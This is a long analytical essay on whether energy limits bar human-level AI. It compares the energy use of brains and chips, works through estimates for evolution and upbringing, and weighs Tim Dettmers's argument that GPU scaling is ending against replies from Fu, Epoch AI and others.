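Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use about 1,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to figures that Yang and Armour cite, and about 485 TWh in 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly a third of what human brains use. If that electricity ran only Rubin chips at their 8-bit peak, they could match the computation of about 390 million brains, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about four million, assuming it performs 10¹⁷.

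Agents could raise the total quickly. If a billion people used them as heavily as Hausfather on 250 days a year, the agents would need another 750 TWh a year. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue for comparing whole societies instead of single brains and chips, because AI might remove more waste from transport and administration than it adds through computing. They offer a framework but do not measure whether it does. They also see waste heat as the eventual limit on computing on Earth.

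Electricity is cheap enough that an efficiency gap hardly affects the price of a single task. At 10 cents per kWh, the 830 Wh that Luo and colleagues measured for a programming task cost about 8 cents. Willison (2026), writing about Couch's estimate, puts his daily use at $15 to $20 of tokens, while 1,300 Wh of electricity costs 13 cents, less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough because token prices may not reflect the real cost of running a model, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* warns, but the margin is wide. Byrnes's imagined 20-kilowatt server could use 200 kilowatts before its electricity cost as much as a $20 hourly wage.

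Hardware currently costs much more than the power to run it. Ho and his colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became very cheap, electricity would be most of the cost, and the ceiling on efficiency would limit how much computing a dollar could buy. At 10 cents per kWh, a dollar of electricity buys about 5 × 10²⁰ 4-bit operations on a Rubin site and would buy about 1.7 × 10²³ at the ceiling. Metavert Meditations' *Human vs. Machine* suggests for similar reasons that machines might be able to do everything people do before they can do it more cheaply. It bases this partly on the claim that brains operate very close to the Landauer limit, which is true only under assumptions like Cannell's.

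Efficiency already matters where power is scarce. A company with a 100-megawatt grid connection can serve more users only by getting more work out of each watt. Nvidia advertises its Rubin systems as producing up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation for one model, though it describes the figures as subject to change. Machines that carry their own energy face a tighter limit. Even the small coding agent in *AgentStop* could use 3% of a laptop's battery on one failed attempt, and a robot whose onboard computer drew 200 kilowatts would have to stay connected to a power line.

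## Must machines pay the energy price of evolution, upbringing or staying alive?

The figures for finished tasks leave out the energy it took to produce whoever did the work. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human brain, parents and teachers spend about twenty years raising and educating each person, and a living body has to keep feeding and repairing itself. Some writers think machines will have to use energy in one of these ways too. If so, human-level AI could take a vast amount of energy even if the finished machine ran on very little.

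### Evolving a mind in a computer

Engineers can imitate evolution in software. They create a population of random programs, test each one, copy the best with small changes, and repeat this for many generations. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that people who produced AI this way could soon extend the process beyond the human level. The roboticist Alan Winfield replied in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* in 2014 that the process would probably require too much energy to be practical.

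Winfield first estimated how much energy natural evolution used. He divided the human line into seven stages, from single cells to hominids. For each stage he multiplied the energy one individual uses before it reproduces by the size of the population and the number of generations. His total was about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule, EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules), but the entries in his table give only about 790 EJ, so he seems to have made a tenfold error. He meant his total as a lower bound, because it leaves out every species off the direct line, including the plants and insects that our ancestors ate. For an upper bound he added up all the solar energy that living things have captured by photosynthesis, about 5.7 × 10¹² EJ. He thought nobody could find out how much of life on Earth was necessary to produce people.

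For machines, Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, used the formula

E = gpe,

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He started from a simulated robot with roughly as many artificial neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. An ordinary workstation can test 100 such robots in each of 1,000 generations in about ten hours. It uses 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per test. Because a human brain has so many more synapses, he expected e to be 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times greater, which makes at most 9 × 10¹³ joules. Complicated creatures also take longer to test, so he settled on 10¹⁷ joules, or 0.1 EJ, without calculating the extra factor of a thousand or more.

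He then multiplied by a million to cover the generations, the population, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the runs that fail. This gives 100,000 EJ for the search, nearly 200 times the roughly 539 EJ that people used in 2010.

Both the energy per test and the number of tests are very uncertain. Suppose a test means simulating a brain for 20 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate. At peak 8-bit speed, Nvidia's Rubin site would use about 25 megawatt-hours (MWh) per test. A million tests would then take 0.09 EJ, less than Winfield allowed for a single test. But a million tests may be far too few, and Winfield called that number very optimistic. Moravec thought natural intelligence had taken up to 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and that many tests would use 9 × 10¹⁰ EJ.

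The estimate covers only one way of building AI. It doesn't apply to the two others Winfield names, which are designing it and reverse-engineering the brain. He also compares computing power to the marble in a cathedral. Builders need a lot of marble, but they also need a design and the skill to carry it out. McCarthy's view on this point is similar.

### Searching more efficiently than evolution did

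Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and including all other animals multiplies the total by ten, there are 10²⁵ neurons. For a computer to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, they put the low end at 10³¹ FLOP/s, but their own inputs give 10³⁴ even with the crudest model, at 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Some AI forecasters have since used counts like this as an upper limit.

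Most natural selection does nothing to advance a search for intelligence. Much of it acts on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Selection can even work against intelligence, because a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature. An engineer could avoid all this, and could test programs on well-chosen puzzles instead of simulating whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no good way to narrow the range. The table shows what each reduction would mean for a calculation that starts at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year, on Rubin chips at their peak 8-bit speed.

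| Saving compared with evolution | Energy needed | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ EJ | 80 million years of human energy use in 2010 |
| 10⁵ | 450,000 EJ | 800 years of it |
| 10¹⁰ | 4.5 EJ | 3 days of it |
| 10²⁵ | 4,500 joules | Two seconds of an electric kettle |

Nobody can establish or rule out a barrier from numbers like these. The search could also be harder than the table suggests, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if Earth was that lucky, running the same process again would almost certainly fail.

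But AI companies train their large models by gradient descent rather than evolution, and gradient descent gets much more information out of each trial. Natural selection acts on little more than how many offspring each animal leaves. In gradient descent, the computer runs a network on some examples, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to find how a small change to each parameter would alter that error. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) explains that this backward step, called backpropagation, calculates these rates of change exactly, but requires the computer to store the network's intermediate results.

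For a network with a billion parameters, one forward and backward pass yields a billion slopes, one for each parameter, and takes about as much computing as three ordinary runs. Learning the same thing by changing one parameter at a time and testing the network again would take about a billion runs. A billion slopes calculated from one sentence still reflect only the information in that sentence, but the number of trials evolution needed is a poor guide to the number a machine needs.

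Designers also start with much of what evolution found. They have electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry cells use to obtain energy, and evolving that chemistry may have taken a large part of all natural selection so far. They can study brains and train models on text by people who already had human intelligence. Winfield agrees that engineers almost certainly won't have to repeat evolution from scratch. To show that the energy evolution used is a barrier for machines, someone would have to prove that even with this head start, no search method could find a human-level program with the energy people have, and Winfield doesn't attempt to prove that with his estimate.

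### The energy of an upbringing

Once evolution has produced a genome, each brain still needs about twenty years of learning. At 20 watts, that takes

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 MWh

for the brain alone. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day raises it to about 17 MWh for the whole body, slightly too much because small children eat less.

Training a large model uses far more. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) cites a figure of 1,287 MWh for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 310,000 MWh. Its calculation starts with an estimated 246 million hours on H100 chips, each with a maximum power of 700 watts, then multiplies by 2.03 for the other computer equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips seldom draw their maximum power. The number of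 chip-hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the result could be well off.

Better numbers are hard to find. Willison complained in February 2026 that the big AI companies still didn't fully publish their energy use. He thought the best data came from a report by the French company Mistral, but it didn't separate training from inference.

The next table divides each model's training energy by four measures of the energy used in a human upbringing. The last uses Epoch AI's figures for total American energy consumption and population.

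| Energy of a 20-year upbringing | MWh | GPT-3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3.5 | 370 | 88,000 |
| Food | 17 | 76 | 18,000 |
| Share of US electricity | 254 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Share of all US energy | 1,600 | 0.8 | 190 |

The bottom row favours the machines, because the human figure includes fuel that power stations burn and the machine figures include only electricity. Still, people learn with much less energy by nearly every measure. But a model learns about far more subjects than one person does, so the table doesn't compare equal amounts of learning. Grok 4 can do a great deal, though not everything people can. Its 310,000 MWh is about a ninetieth of what Winfield allowed for a single test in his evolutionary search, and a hundred-millionth of his total.

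### Altman's comparison

OpenAI's Sam Altman compared training a model with raising a person at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to Futurism, he thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with what a person uses to answer one question. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He counted twenty years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought a fair comparison would measure the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

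Some of the objections were moral. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, didn't want to see technology equated with human beings, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). A blogger wrote in *More Robotic Than the Robots* (One Foot Tsunami, 2026) that training humans is "rather the point of our existence". This objection is also practical, because the energy for training a model is added to the energy for raising people, just as an agent's electricity is added to the energy in a programmer's meals.

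Altman is right that training a model should be compared with raising a person, and a model's answer with a person's answer. The short chatbot replies in the previous section support his claim that AI has caught up, but the long agent sessions don't clearly support it. His addition of evolution is harder to defend. Feeding 100 billion people for twenty years each would take roughly 6,100 EJ, but those people also produced the language and knowledge that models learn from, so if their energy counts toward human intelligence, it should count toward machine intelligence too.

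### Finding a design and copying it

An exchange on an internet forum shows the confusion more clearly. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence may break down because of energy. The post assumes that reversible computing is impractical and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it, so training ever larger models could take too much energy for what it adds.

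One commenter replied that 3 MWh must be enough to train a mind with an IQ of 200, because there are 20-year-olds with such scores and their brains have used about that much. (The commenter priced this energy at no more than $30. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be $300, which hardly matters.) The author called the calculation invalid. A person starts from a genome of about 700 megabytes, and evolution spent millions of years and a great deal of energy on producing it. The commenter answered that setting 700 megabytes of memory to the right values takes very little energy at the physical limit:

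700 × 10⁶ bytes × 8 bits × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹² joules.

Finding those values probably took many exajoules, the commenter agreed, but that was irrelevant to a claim about physical limits.

The commenter is right about what physics allows. The Landauer limit on writing a string of bits depends on how many bits there are, not on how anyone found them. But the author has a point about engineering, because nobody has an equivalent string for a machine. The human genome can't serve as one, since it needs a cell to read it and a body to grow in. Engineers have to search for their own design, and the 3 MWh doesn't include the energy for that search.

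They have to find it only once, though. If training takes energy T, each use takes e, and people use the model N times, the average energy per use is

T/N + e.

If training takes 310 gigawatt-hours and the model is used a billion times, training adds 310 watt-hours (Wh) to each use. Over a trillion uses, it adds 0.31 Wh to each, about the same as the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI estimates for a ChatGPT query. At a billion queries a day, a model would reach a trillion in less than three years. A company that replaces its models sooner spreads the training energy over fewer uses, and a full account would also include the energy used to train experimental models that the company discarded.

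Making the copies takes hardly any energy. At 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, the figure from the previous section, reading a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters out of main memory takes about 80 joules, and sending it to another data centre takes somewhat more. If 88,000 copies of Grok 4 are running, the training energy per copy falls to what one human brain uses during a person's upbringing.

People can't copy what they have learned in this way. Copying a genome takes little energy, so the energy that evolution used can be divided among everyone alive, but every child has to start learning again. If a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 3.5 MWh their brain used during upbringing adds 44 Wh to each hour of work, more than twice what the brain uses in that hour. To establish that upbringing is a barrier for machines, someone would have to show that each machine must repeat all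 of its training, or that finding even one good design takes more energy than people could ever supply.

### Machines that die with their hardware

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a "mortal" kind of computer whose training would have to be repeated in each new machine. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing so that exactly the same model can run on any of them. Hinton pointed out that a machine that learns could do without this uniformity. Engineers could build it from low-power analogue parts that all differ slightly, and it would learn to use its own peculiarities. Its connection strengths would then be useless in any other machine, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. A new machine could learn to imitate the old one's answers, but Hinton calls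 this kind of education "slow and painful".

Mortal computation might therefore save energy in running machines but waste it in training them. Suppose someone built a mortal machine that ran and learned on as little energy as a brain. It would use 20 watts, against about 143 watts for a Rubin site doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak 8-bit speed. A digital copy arrives already trained, but the mortal machine would need 3.5 MWh to learn, and it would have to run continuously for more than three years to save that much. A million mortal machines would need 3.5 million MWh to learn, eleven times what training Grok 4 took.

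Hinton himself expects digital machines to win. Thousands of copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their connections, so every copy learns what the others did. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he called digital networks millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. Digital networks can also use backpropagation, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reports him saying that it scales much better than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware. In his account, the brain uses little power but lacks both advantages. A machine with a power line can have them, so the brain's low power is no sign that intelligence requires mortality.

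The computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston take the idea further. They think human-level AI "may" require mortal computation, partly because today's computers use so much energy to move data to and from memory. A machine that computes inside its memory avoids much of this, but it doesn't have to be mortal. IBM's NorthPole chip also keeps data close to where it is processed, and it is digital, so anyone can load the same network onto another NorthPole. Ororbia and Friston's energy argument is mostly a good argument for moving data less.

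Anyone who argues that mortal computation is a barrier would need to show that a copyable machine can't reach human-level intelligence on any affordable amount of power. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the power to run one such machine is already affordable.

### Bodies that have to maintain themselves

Ororbia and Friston have another reason, which is that they hold intelligent behaviour to be inseparable from an agent's effort to persist in surroundings that could destroy it. The view is much older than large language models. *Wetware network-based AI* traces the idea that life and cognition are the same thing to Heinz von Foerster, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Maturana and Varela called a system autopoietic if it continually produces and maintains itself, as a cell does when it builds its own proteins and membrane. Not everyone in this tradition equates life with cognition. *Unification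 of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* reports that Bitbol and Luisi think a complete metabolism amounts to cognition, while Bourgine and Stewart think a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive.

Recent versions of the argument emphasise that organisms have something at stake. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody gives an organism its goals, and that it has to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that hunger matters to the hungry body, so it is more than a signal that makes an animal look for food.

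A data centre also uses energy, but *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) denies that this counts as metabolism, because the electricity supports a calculation, whereas an organism's metabolism keeps its own structure from decaying. These last two works are mainly about consciousness, but a machine might do people's intellectual work without being conscious. Winfield doubts that human-level robots will arrive soon, but grants that they wouldn't need consciousness.

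In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger does apply the argument to intelligence. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, because it manufactures itself. An algorithm's goals always come from the people who build, train or use it, so on his view no algorithm can be generally intelligent, however large it gets. He predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, they will do it in a biological laboratory.

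Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, answer that survival is one difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated world, and that another hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could demand as much intelligence. They imagine an agent on the internet that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells code, tries out products and drops the unprofitable ones. A person chooses the goal and carries out small tasks on request, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that energy is practically free.

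Much of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Ma and Narayanan treat the ability to invent new goals as a human trait that intelligence doesn't require, while Jaeger includes it in his definition. If human-level AI means AI that can do people's intellectual work, it doesn't matter who chose the goal. Jaeger concedes that programs may outperform people at particular tasks. His more relevant claim is that algorithms can't cope with ambiguous, badly defined problems, which researchers can test by giving algorithms such problems. He would also have to explain why only living matter can cope with them. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that theories that set living systems apart risk "descriptive vitalism" unless they show how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter.

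The need to stay alive would be a barrier for machines only if there were some intellectual work they couldn't do without maintaining themselves. Even then, energy wouldn't be the barrier, because staying alive can take very little of it. By Winfield's figures, a one-milligram worm stays alive on about a millionth of a watt. A resting human body needs up to about 100 watts, a seventh of the maximum power of a single H100 chip.

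## Will chips stop improving before machines match people?

Neither evolution nor upbringing sets an energy price that rules out human-level AI, but its builders could still fail if chips stopped improving before they got there. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that chips have more or less stopped already. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who made his name with methods for running models on less precise numbers, so he knows the hardware well. His argument of 10 December has four premises and a conclusion:

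1. Moving data costs more than computing on it, and the cost rises with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with memory.
2. Graphics processors (GPUs) reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as arithmetic with 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, and these have run out.
3. Engineers can still improve racks, the cabinets in which many chips work together, but those gains will end in 2026 or 2027.
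4. Linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward takes several times as much computing as the last.
5. Therefore AI companies have one or perhaps two years of scaling left before further improvements become physically infeasible.

The conclusion depends on whether the price of computing falls as fast as the amount needed grows. Suppose each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If a dollar also buys ten times as much computing each time, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much as the current one, and soon even the richest company can't afford to continue.

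Dettmers defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a machine that can do everything people do, including physical work. That is a higher bar than human-level AI, which only has to do intellectual work.

### Why chips wait for data

A chip keeps data at several distances from its arithmetic units. The nearest store, the level-1 cache, is small and fast. Larger caches lie further out, and the main memory is on separate chips. Dettmers points out that the caches all use the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Doubling the sides of a square memory quadruples its capacity but also doubles the distance to its far corner.

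Data movement is a serious problem, but he overstates how fast its cost rises by writing that it grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to length. The energy needed to charge a wire also grows in proportion to length.

For example, suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and read 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from main memory, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do. It runs a model with 27 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. To produce one token, it has to read every parameter and do about two operations with each:

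reading: 54 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (3 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 18 milliseconds

arithmetic: 54 × 10⁹ operations ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second) = 0.054 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so making them twice as fast would save almost no time. Engineers have three main ways to deal with this. They can batch about 330 requests, so that the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, although the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation. They can store the parameters in half as many bits, which halves the reading time. And they can split the model evenly across ten chips in a rack, which cuts the reading time to a tenth if the links between the chips are fast enough.

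A model takes at least as long to answer as it takes to read its parameters from memory, according to *Reiner Pope*, StationLM's interview with the head of a chip start-up. Pope also says that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind stacked beside AI chips, is "not getting hugely better".

Nvidia's record supports him. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's best data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Speed at 16-bit arithmetic grew by 69% a year, with 32-bit speeds used for the early chips that had no 16-bit hardware. The speed of reading from main memory grew by only 30% a year. At these rates, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it reads grows more than a hundredfold over 18 years.

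The difference is even greater per dollar. Arithmetic speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year, calculated from the growth in speed and in price. Memory speed per dollar grew by 5.6% a year, a rate at which it takes about 13 years to double. This is the best evidence for Dettmers's first premise.

### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

His second premise holds up less well than his first. Epoch AI calculated the average computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, after inflation. Nearly all of the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

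Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That comparison doesn't test the claim about 2018, because some of the improvement came before 2018. The A100 of 2020 is a fairer starting point, and the GB300 gives about 3.6 times the A100's performance per dollar.

Even this comparison overstates the newer chip's improvement, because Epoch AI seems to have used its speed with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the GPU in the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the improvement over the A100 would be about 2.3-fold, or 18% a year. That is slow by the industry's standards, but performance per dollar clearly didn't peak in 2018.

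The one-off features don't fit the date of the peak either. Dettmers lists 16-bit arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once) among the gains that came after the peak, but Nvidia introduced the first two in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. His forecast is better supported. Designers can halve the length of 4-bit numbers only twice before they reach a single bit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues also think it implausible that such gains can continue.

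Dettmers wrote that the last generation of significant improvements had essentially arrived. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has no format narrower than 4 bits, yet it does 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor. He was therefore wrong about the peak speed of the arithmetic that AI builders increasingly use. Epoch AI's prices stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show whether Rubin is also better value.

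Chip prices also include profits. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much performance from Google's TPU v6e as from Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because the figures use what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, but what Nvidia charges its customers for the GB300. Competition could reduce Nvidia's margin without any advance in hardware. Ordinary silicon is also still far below the efficiency ceiling that Ho and his colleagues estimated, though their estimate leaves out main memory.

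### How much of a chip goes unused

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads Together AI's work on GPU software, answered in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that running the finished models often uses less than 10%. He expects that better software, and designing chips and models together, will recover much of the unused speed.

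A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it delivers. Raising a training run's utilisation from 20% to 100% would get five times as much computing out of the same chips, which equals about four years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year. A rise from 5% to 100% would equal seven or eight years. These are upper limits, because nobody expects to reach 100%.

Dettmers can respond with his point about "useless FLOPS", meaning arithmetic that memory can't keep up with. In the example above, most of the chip sat idle because memory couldn't keep up, even though the software had no fault. Fu and Dettmers can agree that utilisation is low and still disagree about how much of the idle capacity anyone can use.

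Software can recover some of it. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how, in 2026, engineers took 26 days to make AMD's MI355X chip produce 110 times as many tokens per second with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without changing the hardware. But they started from a very low 20 tokens per second per chip, just after they first got the model running. Part of the gain came from storing the parameters in 4 bits, which Dettmers counts among the features that designers can add only once.

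SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel makes a bigger claim in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He thinks engineers who design the model, its software and the chip together can combine many twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take between six and seven independent doublings. He gives the real example of DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, but the hundredfold total is an analyst's forecast.

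Utilisation is hard to measure. Ahn, Migdal and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia devised a measure that uses two counters on the chip, so it doesn't depend on what the software reports. After a correction, it came within 2 percentage points of the usual software-based figure in controlled experiments. But across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between the two was only 0.78, so Fu's 20% is best read as approximate.

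### Models trained on older chips

Fu also argued that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they didn't reflect what the newest chips would make possible. Sales figures support this. By Epoch AI's estimates, buyers spent about $8 billion on Blackwell chips in 2024 and about $130 billion in 2025, two-thirds of that year's total. A chip may also sit unused for months after it is sold.

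New chips also reach some users much later than others. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, the GB300 filled the exhibition hall, while smaller AI firms still talked about the H100 and scientists about the A100. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, guessed that the broader AI market might wait another year for Blackwell. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, gives another reason for delay, which is that the first systems of a new generation are too few to serve a larger model to every user, so it makes sense for a company to train its next model on them and release it once there are enough systems to serve it.

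This means Dettmers concluded too quickly that the models of 2025 had plateaued. But the delay doesn't remove his longer-term worry. If chips stopped improving, models would catch up within a year or two and then stop gaining from better chips.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), recorded in January. They still disagreed about hardware, but agreed that AI's importance depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu thought agents had crossed a threshold even in writing low-level GPU programs, which he called the "final boss", and Dettmers thought agents should write 90% of all code and text. Both stressed that a person has to break up the task and judge the result.

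By then Dettmers had said that an AI model wrote more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from ideas he had dictated. He had also spent over 100 hours building an agent system to handle his email, but when he timed himself using it, he found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

### Does linear progress need exponential resources?

Dettmers gives two reasons for his fourth premise. Resources take up space, so they interfere with each other as people pool more of them. Ideas in the same field overlap, so each refinement adds less than the one before. He presents the premise as a general law of progress and cites particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have not answered the biggest questions.

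The data on AI support half of this argument. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent improvement on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run, but that the price of any fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, a result that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. If only chips improved, at 49% a year, it would take nearly six years. These prices are for running models, and the price of training them may not fall as fast. But Dettmers's cancelling-out argument covers only GPUs, which are one of several things that make AI cheaper.

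Whether progress looks linear also depends on what people measure. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, its successor 99%, and the one after that 99.9%. Accuracy rises by 9 points and then by 0.9, which looks like a severe slowdown. But the average number of steps up to the first mistake goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Someone who wants an agent to work alone for a day will care more about the second measure.

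Even if Dettmers is right about exponential costs, it doesn't follow that progress will stop before machines match people. He would also need to estimate how far current models are from doing everything people do, and he doesn't. If they are two steps away, companies may be able to pay for both.

### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

AI companies face hardware limits unrelated to any end of progress in chips. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to connect the two. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could have outbid the makers of phones and other products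 for more logic, but there was hardly any more memory or packaging to buy.

These shortages exist partly because data is hard to move. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that the packaging places the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four companies' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed near 13–14%.

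Still, manufacturers can relieve these shortages by building more memory factories and packaging lines, whereas the limit set by the length of a wire is physical. Packaging was the tightest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, but the main bottleneck has since shifted. Electricity supply can also be expanded. Nvidia's best chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025. At the Rubin site's 2,500 watts per chip, a million chips would need 2.5 gigawatts. That much capacity takes years to build, but no law of physics forbids it. Limits like these determine how soon companies can train larger models and how many people can use them.

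Companies can also buy machines that are less affected by the memory problem. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading laboratories are evaluating systems from Cerebras and Groq that are built to answer very quickly. These systems keep much more of a model in memory on the chip itself. But each chip holds far less than a GPU with its stacks of memory, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

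### An earlier forecast, and what has come due

Dettmers has predicted an early end to chip improvement before. In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, he estimated that a computer would need at least 10²¹ FLOP/s to run the brain's algorithms, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. Carlsmith later thought it unlikely that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

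The 2015 figure is so high largely because Dettmers multiplied the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches that receive their signals, as if a program had to do a separate calculation for every pair. But each branch has only a minority of the neuron's synapses. A program could update each synapse, add up the results for each branch, and then combine the branches. Counting this way, and skipping inactive synapses, gives a total very roughly 50,000 times lower, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

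On paper, the peak 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin site exceeds even Dettmers's original number. By 2021 he had gone further and predicted that computers would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years", with perhaps a hundredfold gain in capability still to come. But the computing that an average dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. He was wrong about the date, though the hundredfold limit may still prove right.

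His 2015 forecast was that human-level AI was extremely far away, while his 2025 forecast did not say how far away it was and instead argued that chips would soon stop improving. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is right, a single modern chip already has enough arithmetic speed to match it, so an end to chip improvement would not rule out human-level AI.

His current deadlines haven't arrived. The one to two years he gave scaling in his essay end in December 2026 and December 2027, and he expects improvements to racks to run out in the same period. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for its Rubin systems, which would be a large gain if customers see it in practice. Models have kept improving in 2026, but this alone doesn't refute him, because he predicted the end of gains from scaling and allowed that research and software might still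 produce better models. Testing his prediction at the end of 2027 would require separating those sources of progress.

Better scores on digital tasks also can't settle Dettmers's claim about AGI, because his definition includes physical work. He could be right even if machines did all of people's intellectual work. A model can learn programming from a huge supply of existing code and check its attempts in seconds, but a robot has to learn how cloth folds or how a screw sticks. Dettmers argues that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect and that the world itself is too complicated.

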